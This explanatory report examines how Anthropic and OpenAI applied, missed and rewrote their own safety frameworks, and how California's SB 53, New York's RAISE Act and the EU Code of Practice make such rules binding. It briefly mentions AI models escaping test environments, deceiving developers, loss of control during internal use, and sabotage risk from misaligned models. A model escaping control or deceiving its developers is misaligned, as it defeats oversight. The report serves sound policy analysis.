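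Anthropic limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. It did so even though its Responsible Scaling Policy does not require a separate review before staff begin using a model.

The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for the next generation of models. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

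In the passages announcing these delays, Amodei referred to what "we believe" more capable models need. He cited neither a capability threshold nor the policy's standard for classifiers. His standard may be stricter than the written one, but outsiders cannot compare the two until Anthropic publishes his.

Anthropic also adopted one experimental rule with a fixed waiting period. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei would like a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models across the industry. Someone at Anthropic will have to decide which models advance the frontier, but the rule otherwise leaves little to interpretation.

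### What did the November delays cost?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors do not seem to have objected. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

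The rise does not prove that the delays had no downside for Anthropic, or that investors liked them. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions unconfirmed rumours from the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which could also have moved the price. The article also reports a more tangible downside. Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and had already moved dozens of others. That leaves fewer people to make the next model more capable.

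Anthropic may have benefited from the delay too. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A public delay answers some of that criticism. It can be sincere and still help the company's reputation, and a company gives up less by delaying if it expects its main rival to slow down as well.

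### Risks that remain when a model stays internal

Holding back a release protects the public from people who would misuse the model, but the company could still lose control of it while using it internally. The Hugging Face incident happened during OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic's limit on staff use and its 14-day wait address this risk, but its pause on general releases does not.

Some critics therefore want limits on development as well as on release. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke at the protest outside its headquarters. Nolan reports that the protesters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors.

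OpenAI has accepted a looser principle, writing in its 1 September announcement that developing such models responsibly requires "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient". The announcement gives no measure of when protections become insufficient, so the company would again have to decide case by case.

### Why outsiders rarely see what a rating changed

Judging a rating's effect requires knowing what the company would have done without it. If OpenAI planned to release Astra on 20 August, the rating and the July incident delayed the release by two weeks. If it always planned to launch on 3 September, they changed the safeguards but not the date. OpenAI did not publish a planned date, and Axios noted on 7 August that the timing was unclear. GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to judge because the Journal learned that a launch was due in October.

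An engineering team that expects a High rating may also drop a risky feature months before launch, or spend longer on a filter, without any public announcement. The public record therefore probably understates this kind of influence. Announced pauses may make ratings look more influential than they are, because a company can describe a gap in its schedule as a safety measure.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one generation of models and now need its computers for the later stages of their training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. An employee might well report an outright lie, but would have less to report if the pause was both a real precaution and convenient for the training schedule. The transfer of more than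 100 staff is better evidence of a real change, since a natural gap between training runs would not require moving them.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times something forces its decision in ways that are not obvious. Readers of the announcement see only the decision and the reason the company chose to give.

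Launch schedules and training plans from before each decision would largely show whether risk levels changed the releases, but neither company publishes them. The table therefore relies on the reasons the companies gave and on what their frameworks required. The last column is a judgement about whether the written rule would have made the decision hard to avoid.

| Decision | Written rule invoked | Who decided | Known commercial cost | Rule or discretion? |
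|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Threshold for biological and similar weapons, as a precaution | The chief executive and the RSO, under the policy | Extra safeguards; no announced delay | Mostly the rule |
| OpenAI rates ChatGPT agent High for biology, July 2025 | High threshold, as a precaution | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the SAG | Extra safeguards; no announced delay | Mostly the rule |
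| Anthropic withholds Mythos-class models from the public, April to June 2026 | None for cyberattacks | Anthropic; no individual named | About two months without general sales | Discretion |
| OpenAI slows and restricts Astra, August to September 2026 | Critical threshold for cybersecurity | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the SAG | Delayed research, costly monitoring, limited cyber features | Both; the July incident also contributed |
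| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No risk level; a 2025 promise to consider deception and reliability | OpenAI; its head of safety systems gave the reasons | A product planned for October | Discretion |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Alert procedure for the initial stop; none for the length | OpenAI; no individual named | Eleven days of training and evaluation | Mostly discretion |
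| Anthropic pauses general releases of new frontier models, announced 30 November 2026 | None cited | Anthropic; announced by the chief executive | Some launches postponed, with no end date | Discretion |
| Anthropic limits internal use of a frontier model, announced 30 November 2026 | None cited | Anthropic; announced by the chief executive | Less help from the model for its own staff | Discretion |
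| Anthropic delays pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027 | None cited | Anthropic; announced by the chief executive | At least six weeks | Discretion |

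## When have companies broken or rewritten their own rules?

When a company's own rule would hold up a release, the company can break the rule, decide that it does not cover the case, or change it. Outsiders need different evidence for each, although critics often call all three broken promises. If the company skips a required test, an employee who sees this can report it as a fact. If it interprets the rule narrowly, outsiders are left to argue about the wording. If it amends the rule, it can truthfully say afterwards that it is following its policy.

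### Requirements that companies missed

The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) lists four ways the company fell short of "the full letter" of the policy in its first year (Anthropic, 2026). Two were minor. Staff finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline because they were still improving the tests. They also replaced some placeholder tasks in an autonomy test without amending the policy, though the policy could be read as requiring an amendment.

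The other two lapses affected what the tests could show. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, which testers use to get a model's best performance. One missing technique was best-of-N, in which the model attempts a task several times and only the best attempt counts. If a model succeeds one time in ten, a single attempt will usually fail, but ten independent attempts have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one success. An attacker can keep trying, so weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating the model's abilities was low.

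Anthropic's policy also required a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. The buffer was a sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. For one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish this buffer. Its techniques could not produce confident predictions, so it relied on rough ones.

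Anthropic volunteered the information about all four lapses and judged for itself that they posed minimal risk. It then relaxed two of the rules it had missed, extending the deadline to six months and replacing the fixed buffer with informal estimates. Both changes have a reasonable explanation, since rushed tests are often worse and no company can follow a rule that requires a measurement science does not yet support. But a company that loosens a rule after missing it can comply the following year without changing what it does. Anthropic responded better to the weak elicitation, by starting to track the gaps systematically.

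OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 with users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft denied this to the New York Times in 2024, then confirmed it. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither company had a published framework at the time, but the rule was clear about who had to approve a release. It failed because Microsoft could go ahead without asking, and the people who knew did not tell the directors.

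In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the newspaper. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. The staff did complete the tests, so this is weaker evidence of a broken rule than the test in India. A rule that requires testing but sets no minimum time for it allows this kind of haste.

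### Rules that Google read narrowly

In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish safety reports for significant public releases of new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card for it, Google's name for a system card, 22 days later. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google considered the model an "experimental" release, had already tested its safety, and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

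In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit. Google told TIME that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

Google's reading of its promise fitted the wording better than the purpose. Distinguishing an experiment from a release can be useful, since a company might reasonably show an unfinished model to a few hundred testers before it writes a full report. But Google opened this experiment to the general public within days, and a member of the public who misuses a model can do as much harm whether or not it is labelled experimental.

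A second dispute concerned Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends more computing power on a question and explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google upgraded it in February 2026 without a new round of safety evaluations, saying that the earlier ones applied. This is plausible if the underlying model had changed little and the earlier tests had tried hard to draw out its abilities. But a better reasoning mode can bring out abilities that those tests missed. Google reported that the upgrade scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 45.1 per cent for the version it had announced in November. Although the puzzles don't measure dangerous abilities, such a large gain was a good reason to repeat at least the quicker tests that do.

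Companies sometimes interpret their own rules in ways that do not favour their launch schedules. OpenAI read its criterion for the Critical level broadly when it rated Astra, but its reading of its framework for another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, led to an allegation under California law. Vague wording allows both strict and lenient readings, and outsiders usually learn which one a company chose only after the release.

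### A security standard narrowed eight days before it applied

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. One revision took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. Those protections include a security standard meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. Before the revision, the only attackers the policy explicitly excluded from that standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service.

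Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also excluded all "sophisticated" insiders from the threats its security standard covered. A footnote defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without this access, such as an office manager who tried to copy the weights.

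Anthropic called this a minor revision. The ASL-3 protections mainly address the danger that many people with modest skills will get help with a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic argued that this was more likely to happen if someone found a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, than if an employee stole the weights, which only a relatively small number could do. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but it was equally true when the company wrote the earlier version.

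Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, later described confusion about what the standard meant in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Some people believed it required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic for the time Anthropic had. Others thought it did not require protection against sophisticated insiders, and he believes the company probably meets this lower bar. The text of version 2.2 matches the second interpretation.

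Six weeks earlier, in version 2.1 of its policy (March 2025), Anthropic had dropped a related promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. When Opus 4 came out, the policy still described the next set of safeguards, ASL-4, only in outline. Anthropic planned to add the details in a later update.

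### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Anthropic never completed the ASL-4 standard. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which no longer required the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

Under the old commitment, if a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not provide at once, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those were impossible too, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, and in the case of a security failure it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable as the withdrawn one until the company met the security standard. Anthropic promised to run exercises to make sure it could carry out such a pause.

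Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to keeping the ASL-3 protections. At its higher thresholds, the old policy required security against theft by governments, which the new policy only recommends to the industry. In return, Anthropic promised to publish regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and to cover some models that customers could not use.

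The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was finding hard to rule out. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February, two weeks before the threshold was removed, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Anthropic kept some of the work the threshold would have required, because it had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for its most capable models, but it no longer had to conclude that the risk was acceptable.

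Some changes attracted less attention. Version 2.2 required the chief executive and the RSO to send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead with a deployment, while version 3.0 required them to send it promptly after approving a Risk Report. The directors never had a formal veto over an ordinary release, but under the earlier rule they were entitled to hear of it while they could still object. Version 3.0 also dropped the exercises in pausing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), worries that without such preparation a pause "won't even be considered".

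Version 3.0 also dropped cyberattacks, which the old policy had kept under assessment without setting a formal threshold. GovAI notes that Anthropic gave no explanation, and suggests that the company may have come to think such attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Amodei has since said that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models that same month. Soon afterward, the company made one of its costliest decisions, keeping those models from the public because of their skill at hacking. That decision may have been unrelated to the policy change.

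### Smaller revisions since February 2026

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in its first five months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists every revision. The table sorts the main changes by whether they reduced or increased the policy's requirements.

| Version | Looser or narrower | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longer testing interval; no fixed safety buffer; wider exception for competition | New threshold for AI research; more internal criticism and outside advice |
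| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes insiders with access to weights | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral pause; strongest security becomes a recommendation | Risk Reports; public roadmap; some internal models covered |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubled productivity of researchers does not meet the threshold for automated research | None |
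| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A model must be able to replace scarce experts to reach the threshold for new weapons | The threshold covers weapons as harmful as COVID-19, not only far worse ones |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI progress must actually speed up to meet the threshold for automated research; fewer staff are sure to see full Risk Reports | Anthropic must disclose when it has redacted a report |

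Not every revision in the log weakened the policy. Version 3.2 gave the trust a real power, and version 3.3 made the threshold for new weapons broader in one way and narrower in another. The old threshold covered weapons far worse than COVID-19 if a model gave "significant" help with them. The new one includes less destructive weapons but requires the model to stand in for a rare specialist. A model that gave useful advice to a team that already had such a specialist might have met the old threshold but not the new one.

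Versions 3.1 and 3.4 of Anthropic's policy both changed the threshold for automated research. Under version 3.4, AI tools that double a laboratory's rate of progress do not meet the threshold if progress would otherwise have halved because researchers were running out of easy improvements, since the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic's explanation is that it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. This makes sense, but the change also let the company rely more heavily on AI to do research without a higher risk rating.

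In November, four months after narrowing the threshold's definition, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold anyway. This is evidence against the suspicion that the company amended the definition to avoid that result. The frequent changes still make comparisons over time difficult, since a reader who sees that a model is below "the automated research threshold" also needs to know which definition was in force at the time.

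### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI has published fewer versions of its Preparedness Framework, but it also rewrote the framework substantially in April 2025. It reduced the number of risk levels from four to two and stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, saying it would handle persuasion through its rules on model behaviour and product use. A model could therefore no longer receive a higher risk level for being unusually good at changing people's political views.

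The same revision added the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards, with a public acknowledgement, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

In August 2026, while still assessing Astra, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules again. It has since made the changes in stages. On 1 September it set the standard for safeguards on Critical models, which the 2025 text had left for later, and two days later it released Astra under that standard. Later that month it was developing rules for safety documentation during training. In November it described its safety reviews for each stage of a model's life.

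Most of these changes add requirements, unlike Anthropic's replacement of its pause commitment. But OpenAI wrote its standard for Critical models when it already had such a model to sell, much as Anthropic settled the scope of its security standard in the week before it released Opus 4. Both companies knew which model the rule would affect and what they would lose under a stricter version. OpenAI has also spread its new rules over several announcements, which makes it harder to tell which parts of the 2025 framework they replace.

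### What happens if a competitor is less careful?

Anthropic's old policy always had an exception for competition, which made it less unconditional than many readers believed. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless and clearly malicious developer nearly causing a global catastrophe. The second version had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic lowered them, it would make the case for regulation to the US government.

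Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic had to meet a high standard unless it could justify an exception. Now it starts from a lower standard and promises more only in the circumstances described in an appendix on competitors. The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that meet the threshold for automated research.

If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their protections. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development or release.

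Mowshowitz points out that these promises don't cover the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a strong competitor with worse protections and no significant lead. If the two companies were a month apart, for example, neither promise to delay would apply, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and its competitors would not all be safe. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause, and the company says it would strongly consider doing so in this situation, but the policy would not require it. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promises probably don't cover most real decisions.

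OpenAI's exception is narrower in one respect, because it lets the company lower its safeguards only after a rival has released a dangerous model. Anthropic's old clause also applied when a rival was on course to cross a threshold, which is harder for a company to check than a release.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful company stops while others continue, it loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models and its influence over standards and laws, and less careful developers then set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation had not yet arisen, but it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

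Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post published with the new version. It had expected its thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, and it could not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. US politics had also turned towards competition and economic growth. Finally, one company could not achieve some of the security that the higher levels seemed to demand, since RAND had concluded that its own strictest standard would probably require help from national security agencies.

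Karnofsky, writing from inside Anthropic, says its leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Declaring that a model had crossed one could have forced a long pause, and he saw little public benefit in that. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it.

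This is a serious argument, because an inaccurate rating can be worse than a weak rule. Staff who know that a finding will stop the company's work for a year have a strong reason not to find it. Under the new policy, they can report a high risk without automatically triggering a pause. But the argument also reduces confidence in the old ratings, since an assessor under that much pressure may not notice its effect. The same argument would apply to almost any rule that attaches a serious consequence to a test result, including rules that people accept in other industries. Those industries usually respond by giving the assessment to someone who would not be affected by the consequence.

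GovAI was critical of the new policy at first, particularly the loss of the pause commitment, which it thought would make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. It became more positive after studying the details. In its view, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it openly. GovAI preferred the last, partly because it had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. It also thought using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate the risk it was adding.

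GovAI thought Anthropic could have been honest without giving up so much. The company could have promised a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any model above a set capability level. Neither would have forced it to stop while its rivals continued. The collective action problem is therefore a better reason for dropping a commitment to pause unconditionally than for having no smaller binding rules.

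### Did the old promise ever bind Anthropic?

In the first of his two posts on the new policy, subtitled *A Matter of Trust*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises on which people had based important decisions, though he credits the company with announcing the change in advance. He thinks breaking them will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's commitments, which would worsen the collective action problem that Anthropic describes.

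Karnofsky accepts part of this. He regrets that the old policy gave the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and says the company is responsible for that impression. He also points out that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but a reservation in a footnote does not excuse the company if its staff told people the policy was binding. A critic who replied to him in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described it that way. The critic also recalled employees saying that outsiders should hold the company to it. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with Karnofsky's admission and with GovAI's observation that Anthropic failed to correct the misunderstanding.

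Mowshowitz objects to the new text because "they can change the contents at any time", so readers have to trust the company. Anthropic promises strong arguments for safety in some circumstances, but it decides whether those arguments are strong. He summarises version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thinks a model no longer has to pass a gate before release. This slightly overstates the change, since the RSO must still approve relevant deployments, but the policy no longer gives the officer a fixed standard for refusing.

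Karnofsky's account suggests that a promise can bind a company even if the company later revises it because it has become hard to keep. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the RSP. The work required many departments to cooperate, including some with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal that the company's leaders had publicly endorsed. He also describes enormous pressure to avoid triggering the higher thresholds, which people would not have felt if they had expected the company to ignore its rules.

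The promise therefore constrained Anthropic as long as meeting it was difficult but possible. Anthropic changed it before it could require a long pause. The company made the change publicly, gave its reasons, and lost some trust as a result. But the people who most needed Anthropic to keep the promise were worried about exactly the situation in which it now says it might not stop.

### Can a good record replace a written rule?

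Amodei has defended Anthropic by pointing to its decisions. *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026) reports a long post that Amodei wrote on 21 October in reply to Nathan Calvin, the chief strategy officer of Encode AI. Calvin had criticised Anthropic's response to a dispute over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill. The exchange raised the same question as version 3.0, whether people should trust the company, although it was not directly about that version.

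Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. The best known is the delay of Mythos-class models, which he said lasted from February to June 2026. He estimated that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also said that rivals sometimes used Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it, and that the company had turned away firms under Chinese control. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's criticisms better.

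He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible company sets an example that others feel pressure to follow. He argued in October that this works only if the company is at the frontier. Some evidence supports his concern about losing that position. That month Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Z.ai had published no safety framework by the summer. A much longer delay by Anthropic would not have stopped this ability from becoming available.

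In a footnote to his November essay, however, Amodei says the strategy still works, but less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. That weakens the case against pausing. A company would have a strong reason never to pause if falling behind meant losing all its influence. But if it would lose only some, it has to weigh that loss against the harm a pause might prevent, and the answer will depend on the model.

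The nine decisions are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up revenue for safety. They are weaker evidence about its rules, because Amodei chose the examples and the Mythos delay did not depend on any threshold in the policy. The list may reassure readers who trust him, but it reveals little about what Anthropic would do under another chief executive or with much less money.

In February, Karnofsky wrote that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. Six months later, OpenAI held back its largest training run, partly because of a risk level. Anthropic has since delayed the training of its next models by six weeks, though no rule required it. These delays are much shorter than the pauses Karnofsky had in mind, which might last years, but they show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks and still compete.

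Some critics consider such voluntary measures far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, attacks Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses an advanced model in research on stronger ones. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a decisive level of ability. The waits would then add only 84 days in total. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), takes a more mixed view, writing that a company can be the best available option and still be inadequate.

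### Who must approve a change?

Anthropic's rules are harder to change than OpenAI's because Anthropic's board must approve amendments beforehand. The company must also publish the new text and a record of the changes by the day the amendment takes effect.

| | Anthropic's RSP | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes or reviews a change | The chief executive and the RSO propose it | The Safety Advisory Group reviews it |
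| Who must approve it | The board, after consulting the trust | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Who else could stop it | Nobody specified; the trust only advises | The board, by reversing the decision |

Anthropic executives who want to release a model cannot loosen the policy alone, because the board must approve changes. But this requirement was already in force when Anthropic narrowed its security standard and gave up the pause commitment. The directors may have been right to agree, but board approval does little to protect a promise if the same commercial and strategic arguments persuade both the directors and the executives.

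A waiting period would address the timing more directly. Under the US Constitution, a change in the pay of members of Congress cannot take effect until after the next election. An AI company could similarly apply stricter safety rules at once but wait 90 days before applying looser ones, or apply the looser ones only to models it has not yet begun to train. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but it would have had to release Opus 4 under the old wording, delay the release, or publish an exception and explain why it needed one.

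## Which parts does the law make binding?

Until 2026, a company that broke its own framework risked embarrassment but no penalty. California made such a breach punishable on 1 January 2026, and New York will do the same on 1 January 2027. Since August, the European Union has been able to fine developers that manage severe risks badly. Under the two American laws, the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and must then follow what it wrote. The effect of these two laws therefore depends heavily on which document the company submits under them and how much it promises there.

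### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which makes the company's commitments in that framework legally binding.

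The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, safeguards, internal governance, use of outside assessors, and the risks from internal use of its models. The law leaves the content of that approach almost entirely to the company. One developer could promise that a committee of three will review each model, and another that ten outside laboratories must approve it. Both would probably satisfy the duty to describe a review before release. But the second developer would break the law if it released a model that only nine laboratories had approved, even though the first could release the same model with no outside approval.

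SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control. This threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is thousands of casualties. SB 53's definition still excludes most of the everyday harms of chatbots, because they happen to one user at a time.

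When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. It can do this in a system card. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so officials may learn about a dangerous internal model without the public finding out.

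Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. If a model escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's computers but nobody is hurt, the incident may not qualify unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

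SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the company manages them. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that honestly underestimates a model's risk has not necessarily broken the law.

The state will often depend on employees to discover violations. The law bars companies from retaliating against employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and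 share the reports with their directors every quarter. These protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's annual revenue was nearly $20 billion in early 2026, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. At that rate, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. A finding that a company had broken its safety rules might hurt its reputation more than its finances.

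The law does little to stop a company from loosening its rules. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its justification. It does not need anyone's approval and can use the new version immediately. A company could apparently drop a requirement, release a model the next day, and publish the change and its justification three weeks later.

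### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act will require large developers to implement, publish and adhere to a framework, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. They will also have to report safety incidents. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amendments brought the act close to California's law.

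New York will have a more active regulator. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. The department, which already supervises banks and insurers, could add detail to the law without waiting for the legislature. When Hochul signed the original act, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

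### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties directly instead of relying on a company's own promises. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

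These duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice with one detailed way of meeting them, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter concerns the most capable models. It covers three of the matters on which voluntary frameworks are often vague:

- *Accepting risk.* A company must define measurable tiers of risk, allow a safety margin, and explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.
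- *Responsibility.* The company must assign people to oversee the risks, manage them, monitor how well this is going, and provide assurance to the board. The scheme resembles the three lines model that banks use.
- *Independent assessment.* Qualified outside evaluators must test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none.

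METR (2025) published a template for companies, based mainly on this chapter. It covers identifying risks, analysing them, and then deciding whether to accept them. The company still sets its own tiers, but it cannot leave out the decision about acceptable risk, as it can under SB 53.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the act, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether they follow the Code. Meta has to demonstrate compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information. A company that withdrew from the Code would be in Meta's position, since the act would still apply.

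The Commission's powers over these developers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
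| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks, for example by following the Code |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | European Commission |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

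### One company, two frameworks

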